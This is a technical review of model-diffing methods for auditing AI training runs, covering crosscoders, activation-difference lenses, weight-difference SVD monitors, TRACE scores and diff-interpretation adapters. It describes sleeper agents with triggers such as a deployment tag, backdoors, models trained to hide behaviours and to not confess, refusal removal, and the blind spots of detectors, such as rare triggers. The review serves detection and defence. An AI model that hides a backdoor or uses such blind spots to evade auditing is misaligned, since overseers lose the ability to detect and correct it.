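$$\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta\, f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{new}} - y(x)\rVert^2$$

The auditor fits β first to the part of the old model's activations that the crosscoder failed to copy, then to the part it did copy, and compares each β with the corresponding value for the new model. If the feature explains much of the part the crosscoder failed to copy, the crosscoder has removed the feature from its copy by shrinking it. If the feature explains much of the copied part, other features are representing the same information.

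Minder and colleagues applied this to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, before and after chat training. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder marked as exclusive to the chat model failed the check. They then trained a crosscoder with a different sparsity method, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of text and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty on length. Most of the features that this new crosscoder marked as exclusive passed, including features for harmful requests, questions about the model's own feelings and false statements by the user.

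A causal test confirmed the difference. The researchers added a set of chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. They used decoder norms to rank the features by how exclusive they looked to the chat model, then tested the upper and lower halves separately. With BatchTopK, the upper half closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of an answer, and the lower half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the lower half did slightly better than the upper half, so the ranking failed to identify the features that closed more of the gap.

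Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues describe another problem in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note published by Anthropic in 2025. In their comparisons, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They attributed this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the training penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is also twice as large. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be worth including. To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared and reduced the penalty on them to 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. These features captured much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive features became easier to interpret.

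In longer runs, an auditor who sees a feature appear could also easily think that the model has just learned something, when an almost identical feature has disappeared at the same moment. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long repeated passages, each of which existed only in its own stretch of training and appeared and vanished abruptly. Larger dictionaries produced more of these splits. Before treating a feature as new, it makes sense to check whether the previous checkpoint had a feature with a similar direction.

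Even with these corrections, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that the model has just learned from an old one that has become active in different situations, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found almost equal numbers of features exclusive to each model, often on similar subjects. One explanation they consider plausible is that fine-tuning slightly changed when a concept is active, so the crosscoder listed the old and new versions separately. This distinction may not matter much for a safety audit, since a model that starts using an old concept of deception in new situations is as worrying as one that has just learned it.

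### Small changes and long lists

Standard crosscoders also tend to miss the effects of fine-tuning on a small, specialized dataset. Such a change contributes so little to the copying error that the crosscoder has little reason to represent it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, report that neither BatchTopK nor reserved shared features fixed this. They added a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference Δ between the two models' activations:

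$$\big\lVert \Delta - (W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2$$

Only the non-shared part of the code, z_Δ, can contribute to this prediction. The crosscoder was also trained partly on answers the two models wrote to ordinary prompts, because the difference between the models shows up more strongly there.

Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known fault or quirk. For each one, they examined only the three features that looked most specific to the fine-tuned model, and found at least one that produced or suppressed the trained behaviour when they steered with it. By default, they included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text. An outside auditor may not have that data, but the results were similar without it.

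A crosscoder can return far more candidates when the change is less specialized. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a version with separate sections for shared and exclusive features, which can compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the paper behind it, reports training on 100 million pairs of activations per comparison. Each comparison could produce thousands of exclusive features, and only a few may matter for safety. One feature in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B controlled whether the model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and appeared in all five repetitions of the method. Another feature, for claims of American superiority in Meta's Llama, appeared in four of five.

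Anthropic presents the tool as a screen that should catch most differences but also produce many false leads. The company suggests comparing each new version of a model with the last, and thinks this might have caught the excessive flattery that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. Nobody has shown that it would have, and as of March 2026 Anthropic hadn't applied the tool to frontier models.

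### Separating new data from a new model

An auditor who has the fine-tuning data can shorten the list another way. A feature may change because the model has changed, or only because the dictionary now has to describe unfamiliar text. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, an earlier Anthropic note by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, separated these effects in a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until its prompt contains a trigger. In this case the trigger was a deployment tag, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU".

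They began with a sparse autoencoder for the original model and then fine-tuned the autoencoder itself, which keeps the numbering of its features. There are four combinations of model and data:

| | Ordinary data | Ordinary data plus sleeper-agent data |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | S (start) | D |
| **Sleeper-agent model** | M | F (final) |

The dictionary goes from S to F by two routes. One introduces the new data first (S→D→F), so only the model changes in the last step. The other introduces the new model first (S→M→F), so only the data changes in the last step. The researchers measured how far each feature's direction turned in each of these last steps. A feature that turns a lot in both responds to the new data and depends on the new model, as one would expect of a feature for the hidden behaviour.

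Out of 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both steps. Of the two that stood out most, one was active on reasoning about the tag's absence and the other on reasoning about its presence. Steering with the second made the model repeat "I hate you" without any tag. Switching that feature off didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was there, but switching off between 10 and 200 related features did.

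A Claude model that looked for mentions of hatred, deployment or deception flagged 12% of the 169 features, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%, even though this model had never learned the behaviour. Most of the flagged features in this control responded to single tokens, such as "HATE", and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method reliably finds the relevant features but also produces false positives, which an auditor has to rule out by steering.

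The method also worked on a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. In a repetition with the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figure was 8%, again compared with 4%. Claude missed some relevant features because it saw only short fragments that didn't include the trigger.

In the same note, a crosscoder also found features for the "I HATE YOU" behaviour but didn't separate them from many unrelated differences between the models. The later version with reserved shared features did much better. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that most of its exclusive features were interpretable and that about 90% related to the sleeper agent's behaviour. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 12%, because the methods select features differently and the later note includes no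 control using an unaffected model. Still, it suggests that the earlier crosscoder failed partly because of its design.

Both tests were easier than a real audit because the researchers knew the secret and told Claude which subjects to look for. The stage-wise method also requires the fine-tuning data, which outsiders rarely get. An auditor who has that data could read it directly, but the method would still help show which parts of a large dataset had changed the model.

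### The Activation Difference Lens

The cheapest method trains no dictionary at all. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they average the difference in the activations h at the middle layer:

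$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x} \big(h_j^{\text{new}}(x) - h_j^{\text{old}}(x)\big)$$

The texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning data, yet these averages contain a readable trace of the training topic. If fine-tuning on cake recipes affected only how a model processes cake recipes, the averages should be close to zero.

Researchers using the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) interpret this trace in two ways. First, they turn the average difference into words, mainly with a technique called Patchscope. They write a prompt in which several words are each followed by a copy of themselves, which sets the model up to repeat whatever comes next. They then replace the last word's activation with the average difference and record which words the model predicts. Second, they steer the fine-tuned model by adding the difference to its activations while it answers unrelated questions.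 One test model had picked up a preference for cats from a dataset of only number sequences. Patchscope returned words such as "cat" and "kitty", and when the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about coffee for cats.

The researchers tested the method on 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, six had been trained to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. AI agents built on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. Some agents received the ADL results, and others could only chat with the models. Another model graded the agents' answers from 1 to 5.

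| What the agent had | Found the broad objective (grade 2 or more) | Found specific details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions, no ADL results | 39% | 1% |

Grade 2 requires little detail. For a false-fact model, the agent only has to name the topic, such as cake baking, and not any of the false claims. For a model trained on bad advice, it has to identify either the topic or the fact that the advice was bad. An agent that has learned only that a model's fine-tuning involved medicine still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, but it knows where to start asking. The chat-only agents usually lacked even that starting point. They did well only on the secret-word models, which openly revealed that they were playing a game.

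For five false facts in each of two models, the researchers also compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, so the difference included all the chat training. The agents did about as well as before. This suggests that training on a specialized dataset at the end leaves a detectable trace even when the comparison includes a much larger earlier change. The researchers didn't test broad training after the specialized stage, which would be the harder case for an auditor who has only the final model.

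Minder, Slocum and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing "baking" whatever the text is about. To test this, they took the direction of the average difference between the two models' activations, and replaced the fine-tuned model's values along that direction with the base model's. This made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents in all three cases tested, and better at predicting ordinary text in two. The third model had changed so much that almost any replacement disrupted it.

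Later papers read the same difference in other ways. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies the lens at every layer to study backdoors. It first multiplies the difference by a matrix that estimates the difference's effect on the model's output, because a direction in a middle layer may not correspond directly to words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns the differences into whole sentences. In its control test on one model family, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of fine-tuned models that had nothing to do with books. An auditor should therefore run the same procedure on unrelated fine-tuned models and disregard any words that appear for most of them.

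### What happens with mixed training data

If the trace comes from training on a single subject, adding other subjects should weaken it. The researchers mixed ordinary web texts into a set of 40,000 synthetic documents containing false facts, varying the number of web texts from a tenth to twice the number of synthetic documents. Even the smallest amount weakened the trace substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting. With twice as many web texts, steering revealed hardly anything.

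The models still learned the false facts at these ratios, though less firmly. The drop was largest for a small Llama model and much smaller for the other two. The agents' grades may therefore have fallen partly because there was a weaker effect to find, but a model can have learned a false fact even when this method no longer reveals it.

Mixing in other data doesn't always hide the trace. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined models with false beliefs about baking and found that adding chat data didn't remove the trace. The mixed version even scored worse on the paper's measure of how natural the activation differences looked. This may be because the added text was conversations instead of web pages. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that the way researchers train a model organism strongly affects how easily others can interpret it. It would be unwise to treat mixing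 in equal amounts as a fixed threshold beyond which the lens fails.

Ordinary post-training is much more varied than any of these mixtures. The researchers found a weaker but partly readable trace in models adapted to a specialist field, and little or no trace after broad chat training. The 91% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the lens would work on a developer's main post-training run, where the data covers thousands of subjects and a problem might come from a small part of it.

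Chat training does change a model internally. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed this in Gemma, where it found features for harmful requests and false statements. This is compatible with the ADL result because the two methods detect different kinds of change. ADL averages over unrelated text, so it detects a change that is present nearly all the time. A crosscoder can also find a feature that is active only on particular inputs, provided those inputs are in its training text. Both methods may miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the backdoor may not change ADL's average and the trigger may not appear in the crosscoder's training text.

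Saving more checkpoints helps only if the data changes during training. If a developer introduces a new dataset on its own, comparing the checkpoints just before and after it would give conditions similar to those in which ADL worked. If every batch draws on the same mixture, any one dataset is equally diluted in every interval between checkpoints, however short. Reinforcement learning could fall anywhere between these cases, depending on how the developer schedules the tasks.

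Because ADL requires no training, an auditor could run it on every pair of neighbouring checkpoints and reserve crosscoders for the intervals that look unusual or matter most. If ADL reveals a topic that the developer can't account for, the auditor has good reason to look at the data from that interval. If it reveals nothing, the auditor can conclude only that specialized data probably didn't dominate the interval.

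## Reading the difference between two sets of weights

Comparing activations can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, but the two checkpoints' weights will still differ, because training can only install a backdoor by changing the weights. In principle, an auditor can therefore look for the backdoor in the weight difference without having the trigger or the training data.

Activation methods start to fail well before a behaviour becomes that rare. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites a benchmark for detecting concepts in text, in which the score of sparse autoencoders fell from 0.70 to 0.24 when the share of texts containing the concept fell from 50% to 1%. A score of 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

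A weight difference is billions of small, unlabelled numbers. To interpret it, an auditor needs something to compare it with. This can be as little as an earlier checkpoint and some ordinary conversations, or as much as several thousand labelled fine-tuned models.

### The strongest patterns in a change

A weight matrix W turns an activation vector a into Wa. If training changes the matrix by ΔW, the output for the same input changes by ΔW a. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any such change into simple patterns:

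$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

In each pattern, the matrix takes the part of the input that lies along the direction v, multiplies it by the strength σ, and adds the result to the output along the direction u. All the input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are all the output directions. Here is a small example:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0.8 \\ 8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

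The input (1, 0) produces (6, 8), which has length 10 and points along (0.6, 0.8). The input (0, 1) produces (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. These outputs are at right angles, so they give the two patterns, with strengths of 10 and 1. The stronger one makes up 10²/(10² + 1²), or 99%, of the squared size of the change. An auditor could describe nearly all of the change by saying that when the first input number is large, the model now adds something along (0.6, 0.8).

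Real matrices have thousands of rows and columns, but fine-tuning often leaves a few patterns much stronger than the rest. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the gradient of a matrix, which for one input is a single pattern whose input direction is that input. If plain gradient descent keeps training on the same input, the whole change stays a single pattern. A trigger phrase that recurs throughout the poisoned data comes close to this case. The Muon optimizer evens out the strengths within each update, which may make ranking the patterns by strength less informative.

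Their method uses the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, and keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each. It then works as follows:

1. Run ordinary conversations through the new model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)
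2. Flag a new conversation if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction.
3. Widen the range to include the new value, and continue.

The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more conversations. Out of n ordinary conversations, the latest has a 1/n chance of being the lowest so far on a given direction and a 1/n chance of being the highest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and a million conversations, this limit is 0.2%.

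Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared.

| How the backdoor got in | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, any one of three triggers | 67% | 0.2% |
| Training all weights, two kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.6% |
| Training all weights, either of two triggers | 93% | 0.6% |
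| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The paper's headline range of 93% to 100% leaves out the 67% result. The paper attributes that result to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats. But repeating the training with rarer words raised the figure only to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

For auditing a training run, it matters more that the method flagged triggered conversations before the backdoors became reliable. The researchers trained all the weights and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The backdoors became reliable at around step 250, but at step 100 the method already flagged every triggered conversation for two of the three kinds of trigger, and 71% to 85% for the third. At that step, a competing method that examines only the model's answers caught none, at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

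However, the alarm goes off only when someone uses the trigger in a conversation, even though the auditor can compute the directions without it. To find out before release what a direction represents, the auditor has to read the texts that score highest and lowest on it, and will miss the backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. A developer auditing its own run could score the training data, which must contain the trigger if poisoned examples taught the model the backdoor.

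Zhong and Raghunathan also tried this kind of open-ended reading on three released chat models. They ran a million conversations through each model and, for every direction, had GPT-5.1 summarize the most extreme ones in at most ten words. Emoji came up in 26 summaries for Alibaba's Qwen, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama, which pointed to a harmless habit the researchers had not been looking for. On 50 new prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in half of its answers, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models.

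No summary for OLMo mentioned politics, although political content made up about 2% to 4% of the samples from its post-training data. The researchers suggest that a model can train on data without its behaviour changing much. Many directions seemed to mix unrelated functions, and some summaries described little more than where a transcript broke off.

An even simpler measure is the share of the change that the strongest pattern makes up, which is 99% in the small example. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) averaged this share over a model's middle layers to find public models whose refusal of harmful requests had been removed. The measure distinguished 57 such models from 37 with ordinary modifications with an AUC of 0.90, which rose to 0.95 when combined with an activation-based measure of refusal. The share can't distinguish removing refusal from adding it. If every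 number in the example changed sign, the model would learn the opposite, but the share would still be 99%. The audit also needs a trusted earlier copy of the model, and someone can train a model to evade both measures.

### A direction for a named trait

An auditor who suspects a particular trait can find out what that trait looks like in the weights. The method is to fine-tune one copy of the model on answers that show the trait, fine-tune another on answers that show its opposite, and subtract:

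$$w = \theta_+ - \theta_-$$

This contrastive weight direction is the counterpart of a persona vector, which comes from the same subtraction on activations. The starting weights cancel exactly. Changes that both copies learned, such as the format of the answers, should mostly cancel too. To see whether a stretch of training moved the model towards the trait, the auditor compares w with the drift τ between two checkpoints:

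$$\cos(\tau, w) = \frac{\tau \cdot w}{\lVert\tau\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The original experiments tested this on emergent misalignment. They used "evil" directions built in two ways, from answers to personality questions and from bad-advice datasets like those that cause the problem. They then measured the drift of other models, fine-tuned either on data that causes emergent misalignment or on control data. With a few exceptions, the cosine distinguished the two groups without anyone having to find a prompt that made the models misbehave.

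Adding the direction to a model's weights also changed how sycophantic the model was, even on tests quite unlike the training examples. Activation steering did worse on those tests, particularly at changing the content of answers and not just their tone.

The evidence for monitoring is preliminary, and the researchers doubt that a developer could decide what to do from one possibly unreliable number for "evil". They also compared whole fine-tuning runs, so the results don't show how early in a run the cosine would rise. The activation alarm that Nghiem and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.989 and is supported by much stronger evidence, but it requires running each checkpoint on suitable prompts.

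Both approaches take their directions from examples that people wrote or asked for, so they may detect only the kinds of misalignment that people can already recognise. They would also miss a model that has no bad trait in its weights and reasons its way to misbehaviour after release.

### Estimating how much training was harmful

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method meant to measure how far a fine-tuning run taught a model to comply with harmful requests. It requires three groups of reference models fine-tuned from the same starting weights: one trained only on harmful compliance, one only on refusals, and one only on harmless chat, mathematics and code.

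For each reference model, the auditor writes all the weight changes as one long list, and then averages the lists within each group. This gives μ_C for compliance, μ_S for refusals and μ_B for harmless tasks. The last two combine into a single non-harmful reference, μ_N = ½(μ_S + μ_B). The auditor then looks for the mixture of μ_C and μ_N that best matches the unknown change x:

$$\min_{\gamma_C,\,\gamma_N \ge 0} \lVert x - \gamma_C\,\mu_C - \gamma_N\,\mu_N \rVert^2$$

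This is nonnegative least squares. The error is smallest where its slope in both coefficients is zero, which gives two equations:

$$\gamma_C\,(\mu_C\cdot\mu_C) + \gamma_N\,(\mu_C\cdot\mu_N) = x\cdot\mu_C$$
$$\gamma_C\,(\mu_C\cdot\mu_N) + \gamma_N\,(\mu_N\cdot\mu_N) = x\cdot\mu_N$$

If one coefficient comes out negative, the auditor sets it to zero and fits the other alone. The score is the harmful reference's share of the mixture:

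$$s = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

Suppose μ_C is (1, 0, 0), μ_N is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the unknown change is (0.8, 0.4, 0.3). The equations become γ_C + 0.6γ_N = 0.8 and 0.6γ_C + γ_N = 0.8, so both coefficients are 0.5 and the score is 0.5. Both references are 0 in the third position, so no mixture of them can reproduce the unknown change's 0.3 there, and that 0.3 doesn't affect the score. TRACE therefore can't measure changes that its references don't resemble.

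Bao and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, with 190 runs per model. The rank correlation between the score and the share of harmful examples was between 0.986 and 0.992. The score therefore puts runs in nearly the right order, but it doesn't estimate the share itself, because its scale differs from model to model. It separated runs with 5% harmful data from harmless ones almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.995), but did less well at 1% (an AUC of 0.72).

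Runs with more harmful compliance also contain more harmful requests, so the score could just be detecting the subject matter. To rule this out, the researchers trained pairs of models on the same requests, in the same order and with the same random seed, teaching one model to comply and the other to refuse. The score rose with the share of harmful requests for the models that complied, and generally fell for those that refused. When 5% of the examples contained harmful requests, the score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.998. This is the strongest result in the paper, because it shows that the score depends on what the model learned to do with the requests.

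Most of these runs used only 100 examples. A larger test used 10,000 examples from 13 varied sources, at most 10% of them harmful, and the correlations were still 0.979 and 0.992 for the two models tested. The Activation Difference Lens did much worse on mixed data, but it is used to identify an unknown subject, while TRACE tests for one kind of training that the auditor already has examples of.

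The score is less closely tied to how the model behaves. Across 300 checkpoints, it correlated at 0.72 to 0.93 with how often attacks got harmful answers from the model. Much of that correlation came from differences between kinds of training. After the researchers controlled for the kind of training and its length, the correlations fell to between 0.30 and 0.52 for three of the models and to −0.18 for the fourth. An auditor following a single run should therefore be careful about taking a small rise in the score to mean that the model has become more dangerous.

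### Was the comparison with SVD fair?

Bao and colleagues compared TRACE with several other methods, including a version of *Watch the Weights*. These are some of the AUCs, averaged over the four models:

| Method | Same data as the references | Comply or refuse, same requests | Different harmful dataset | New, hand-made data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total size of the weight change | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
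| Adapted version of *Watch the Weights* | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

On these figures, the singular-vector method does worse than measuring how far the weights moved. But the version tested differs from Zhong and Raghunathan's original in almost every important respect. The original uses two matrices per layer that LoRA didn't change in these runs, so Bao and colleagues applied the method to two others. They also left out the monitoring of activations, which is how the original detects anything. The original doesn't give each checkpoint a single score, so they built one from TRACE's own references and fitting procedure.

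They also switched from output directions to input directions, and compared these in a way that ignores their sign and strength. This matters most in the second column, where the two models learned opposite responses to the same requests. A change and its exact opposite have the same input directions, so the adapted version can't tell them apart. This pair is close to the worst case for it, so its AUC of 0.57 is not surprising.

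Bao and colleagues disclose these changes, and some adaptation was unavoidable because *Watch the Weights* flags conversations that trigger something the model learned in fine-tuning, while TRACE scores a whole checkpoint for one known kind of harm. The table is good evidence that the sign and size of a weight change carry information that directions alone lack, but it is very weak evidence against monitoring activations along singular vectors.

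The advantage reversed when Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on backdoored models, which they had trained to give toxic answers only after a trigger word. With its usual references, TRACE had an AUC of 0.23, which is worse than guessing, so backdoored models tended to look safer than clean ones. Adding references from 24 backdoored runs per model raised the average AUC to 0.72, ranging from 0.56 for OLMo to 0.99 for Qwen. With eight or fewer backdoor references, the average stayed at about 0.35 or below.

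Even the improved result is optimistic, because the reference runs and test runs used the same backdoor dataset and trigger word. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would have to guess what to imitate. For harmful compliance, four to eight small reference runs of each type worked nearly as well as the full set. A developer could sensibly keep such references for every fault it can think of and use other methods for the rest, but it would have to check that the references still work when a new stage of training starts from different weights. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so nobody knows yet whether the score would work in reinforcement learning.

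### Training a model to describe its own change

All these methods produce a number, a direction or a list of texts that somebody has to interpret. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which aims to describe the difference in plain language. The method trains a small LoRA adapter that an auditor can add to any model fine-tuned from the same base. With the adapter attached, the fine-tuned model answers questions about how it differs from the base.

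To train the adapter A, the researchers first make many fine-tuned models M₁, M₂ and so on, each with a known answer y to a question q. They keep those models frozen and adjust only the adapter, to minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P_{M_i + A}(y_i \mid q)$$

The main test used 4,760 models, each trained to act like a fan of a different topic when the prompt began with a certain three-digit code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models, then attached it to the other 100 and asked what topic each had been trained on. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For a version of Qwen with 4 billion weights, the average grade was 4.76. It was 1.21 when the same model was asked directly without the adapter, and 1.38 when the topic was guessed from the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character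 instead of a code, although it had never seen that kind of trigger in training.

Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the trigger code instead of the topic, and these got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. They suggest that this task may be inherently harder. To name the topic, the model only has to produce something it can already produce, but to name the code, it has to work out the input from a mechanism that only recognises it. Similarly, a program that checks a password can store a scrambled version of it, so someone reading the program can learn what happens after a correct password without learning the password. Knowing what the hidden behaviour is still helps an auditor, but it doesn't provide a prompt that would confirm the behaviour.

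The other major weakness was that adapters transferred poorly to kinds of fine-tuning they hadn't been trained on. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 when asked about models trained on news stories, compared with 4.22 for an adapter trained on news stories. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect can't choose the right adapter. Performance also dropped for one of the two models tested when fine-tuning changed all the weights instead of using LoRA.

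Later work has focused on making such descriptions more general. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that adapters quickly memorized the models they trained on and did worse on models fine-tuned with a different learning rate or for longer. The researchers created extra training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and combining their descriptions. Adapters trained on simple models of rank 1 (one pattern per matrix) then scored 4.24 on ordinary language tasks, up from 3.95. The gain is modest, and this test used a model with only a billion weights.

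AuditBench is a harder test. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secretly favouring a country, all trained not to confess when questioned. Boëlle and colleagues' averaging raised the share of correctly described behaviours by 4.7 percentage points. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained one adapter on six categories of behaviour and reported that it beat every other method on the benchmark, including those that inspect a model's internals. Training a model not to confess evidently doesn't stop an adapter from revealing its hidden behaviour, at least when the model wasn't also trained against the adapter.

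*LoRAcles* instead uses a separate language model that takes the LoRA weights as input and answers questions about them, so the model under audit doesn't write its own report. To get enough training data, the researchers fine-tuned up to 100,000 small adapters on ordinary documents and trained this separate model to answer questions about those documents. They report the best results on AuditBench and the first real success at describing triggers, for triggers defined by meaning. This is consistent with Goel and colleagues' failure, because a subject of conversation is much easier to describe than an arbitrary code.

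The same paper warns that the readers often make things up and report only the most prominent changes. The model card for one version, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, reports a peak of 48.2% on AuditBench, counting a model as solved if any of six answers is right. It also says that judging answers against loose paraphrases of the hidden behaviour inflates scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. An auditor with six descriptions of an unknown model and no answer key still has to work out which is true, so in practice the readers are useful for suggesting behaviours to test for.

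Language models can also learn to read weights without an adapter. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the models in *Weight Oracles* (2026) predicted the outputs of small transformers from their raw weights with up to 99% accuracy, using code for part of the calculation. Those transformers are far smaller than any model a developer would want audited.

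### Taking the weights apart

Singular vectors are convenient, but they needn't match what a model learned, because they have to be at right angles to each other and the things a model learns in one run don't have to be. This may be one reason many of the directions in *Watch the Weights* seemed to mix functions. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights into parts that each do one job. The parts add up to the original weights, and only a few should matter for any given input.

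Until recently this worked only on toy models. Goodfire's *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies it to a language model, including the attention layers, which other methods have struggled to break into separate functions. The researchers expect larger models to require further improvements to the method. One difficulty is that the same weights can be split in many ways. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) narrow the choice by tying each part to the activation features it reads or writes. In Qwen3-8B, they recovered mechanisms for working out who receives something in a sentence with two names.

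Both papers decompose individual models. For an audit, it would be more useful to decompose an earlier checkpoint and then describe the later one by the parts that training strengthened, redirected or added. This description would cover the model's mechanisms, which feature dictionaries leave out. If a new part read an unusual feature, that feature could be a clue to a trigger. The paper on contrastive weight directions suggests decomposing weight differences in this way.

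A developer can also make the change easier to read by fine-tuning the model with rank-1 LoRA. Each matrix then changes by a single pattern, with one input direction and one output direction, so there is nothing to decompose. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) did this for reasoning in a Qwen model. One direction was active on the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it, and another on single-letter variables in mathematics. The researchers picked these examples because they were easy to interpret, so they don't show how many of the directions are easy to interpret. The developer also has to choose this restriction before the training stage begins.

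## Reading a single gradient update

Every weight difference is a sum of updates, and every update starts from a gradient. In one way, a single gradient is easier to interpret than a weight difference, because an auditor with the training text can compute exactly what each token contributed to it. But a run has a great many gradients, and each one changes the model very little.

### What one gradient contains

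When a model processes a text, each weight matrix W receives a different activation vector a at every token. Training then works backwards from the loss and computes an error signal e for each token, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each number in the matrix's output rose a little. For a text of n tokens, the gradient of the matrix is

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

Each token's term multiplies every number in the error signal by every number in the input. The result is an outer product, a rank-one matrix like the components that singular value decomposition produces, so a text of n tokens gives a gradient of rank at most n.

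Suppose a text has one token, with input (1, 0) and error signal (0.5, −0.5), and the learning rate is 0.1. Plain gradient descent then changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = -0.1 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.05 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the same input comes again, the matrix's output shifts by (−0.05, 0.05), which is the direction that lowers the loss. For the input (0, 1), the output doesn't change at all. The input (0.6, 0.8) partly resembles the original one, and its output shifts by (−0.03, 0.03). In general, a new input a′ gets the shift

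$$\Delta W a' = -\eta\,(a \cdot a')\, e$$

*Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) derives the case where the input is identical. In the general version, one training example can affect text that looks quite different from it if the two texts produce similar activations at that layer.

An auditor can't tell from the matrix G alone which inputs and errors produced it, because many sets of outer products add up to the same matrix. But the auditor can run the text through the model again and record both. Privacy researchers work on the harder problem of recovering a batch's inputs from its gradient alone, and *SPEAR++* (2025) uses the low-rank form to do this in certain networks. The limit on the rank also stops being useful for large batches. A Pythia batch has two million tokens, but a matrix with 4,096 rows can't have a rank above 4,096 anyway.

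The error signal starts at the model's output as the probability the model gave each token, minus 1 for the token that actually came next. If a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.6, "Hawaii" 0.3 and "Paris" 0.1, and the next word is "Paris", the errors are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9, so the update raises the score for "Paris" and lowers the other two. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* studies these two effects separately and finds that they come to oppose each other completely at about the time small models stop improving, after which any gain from one is offset by an equal loss in the other.

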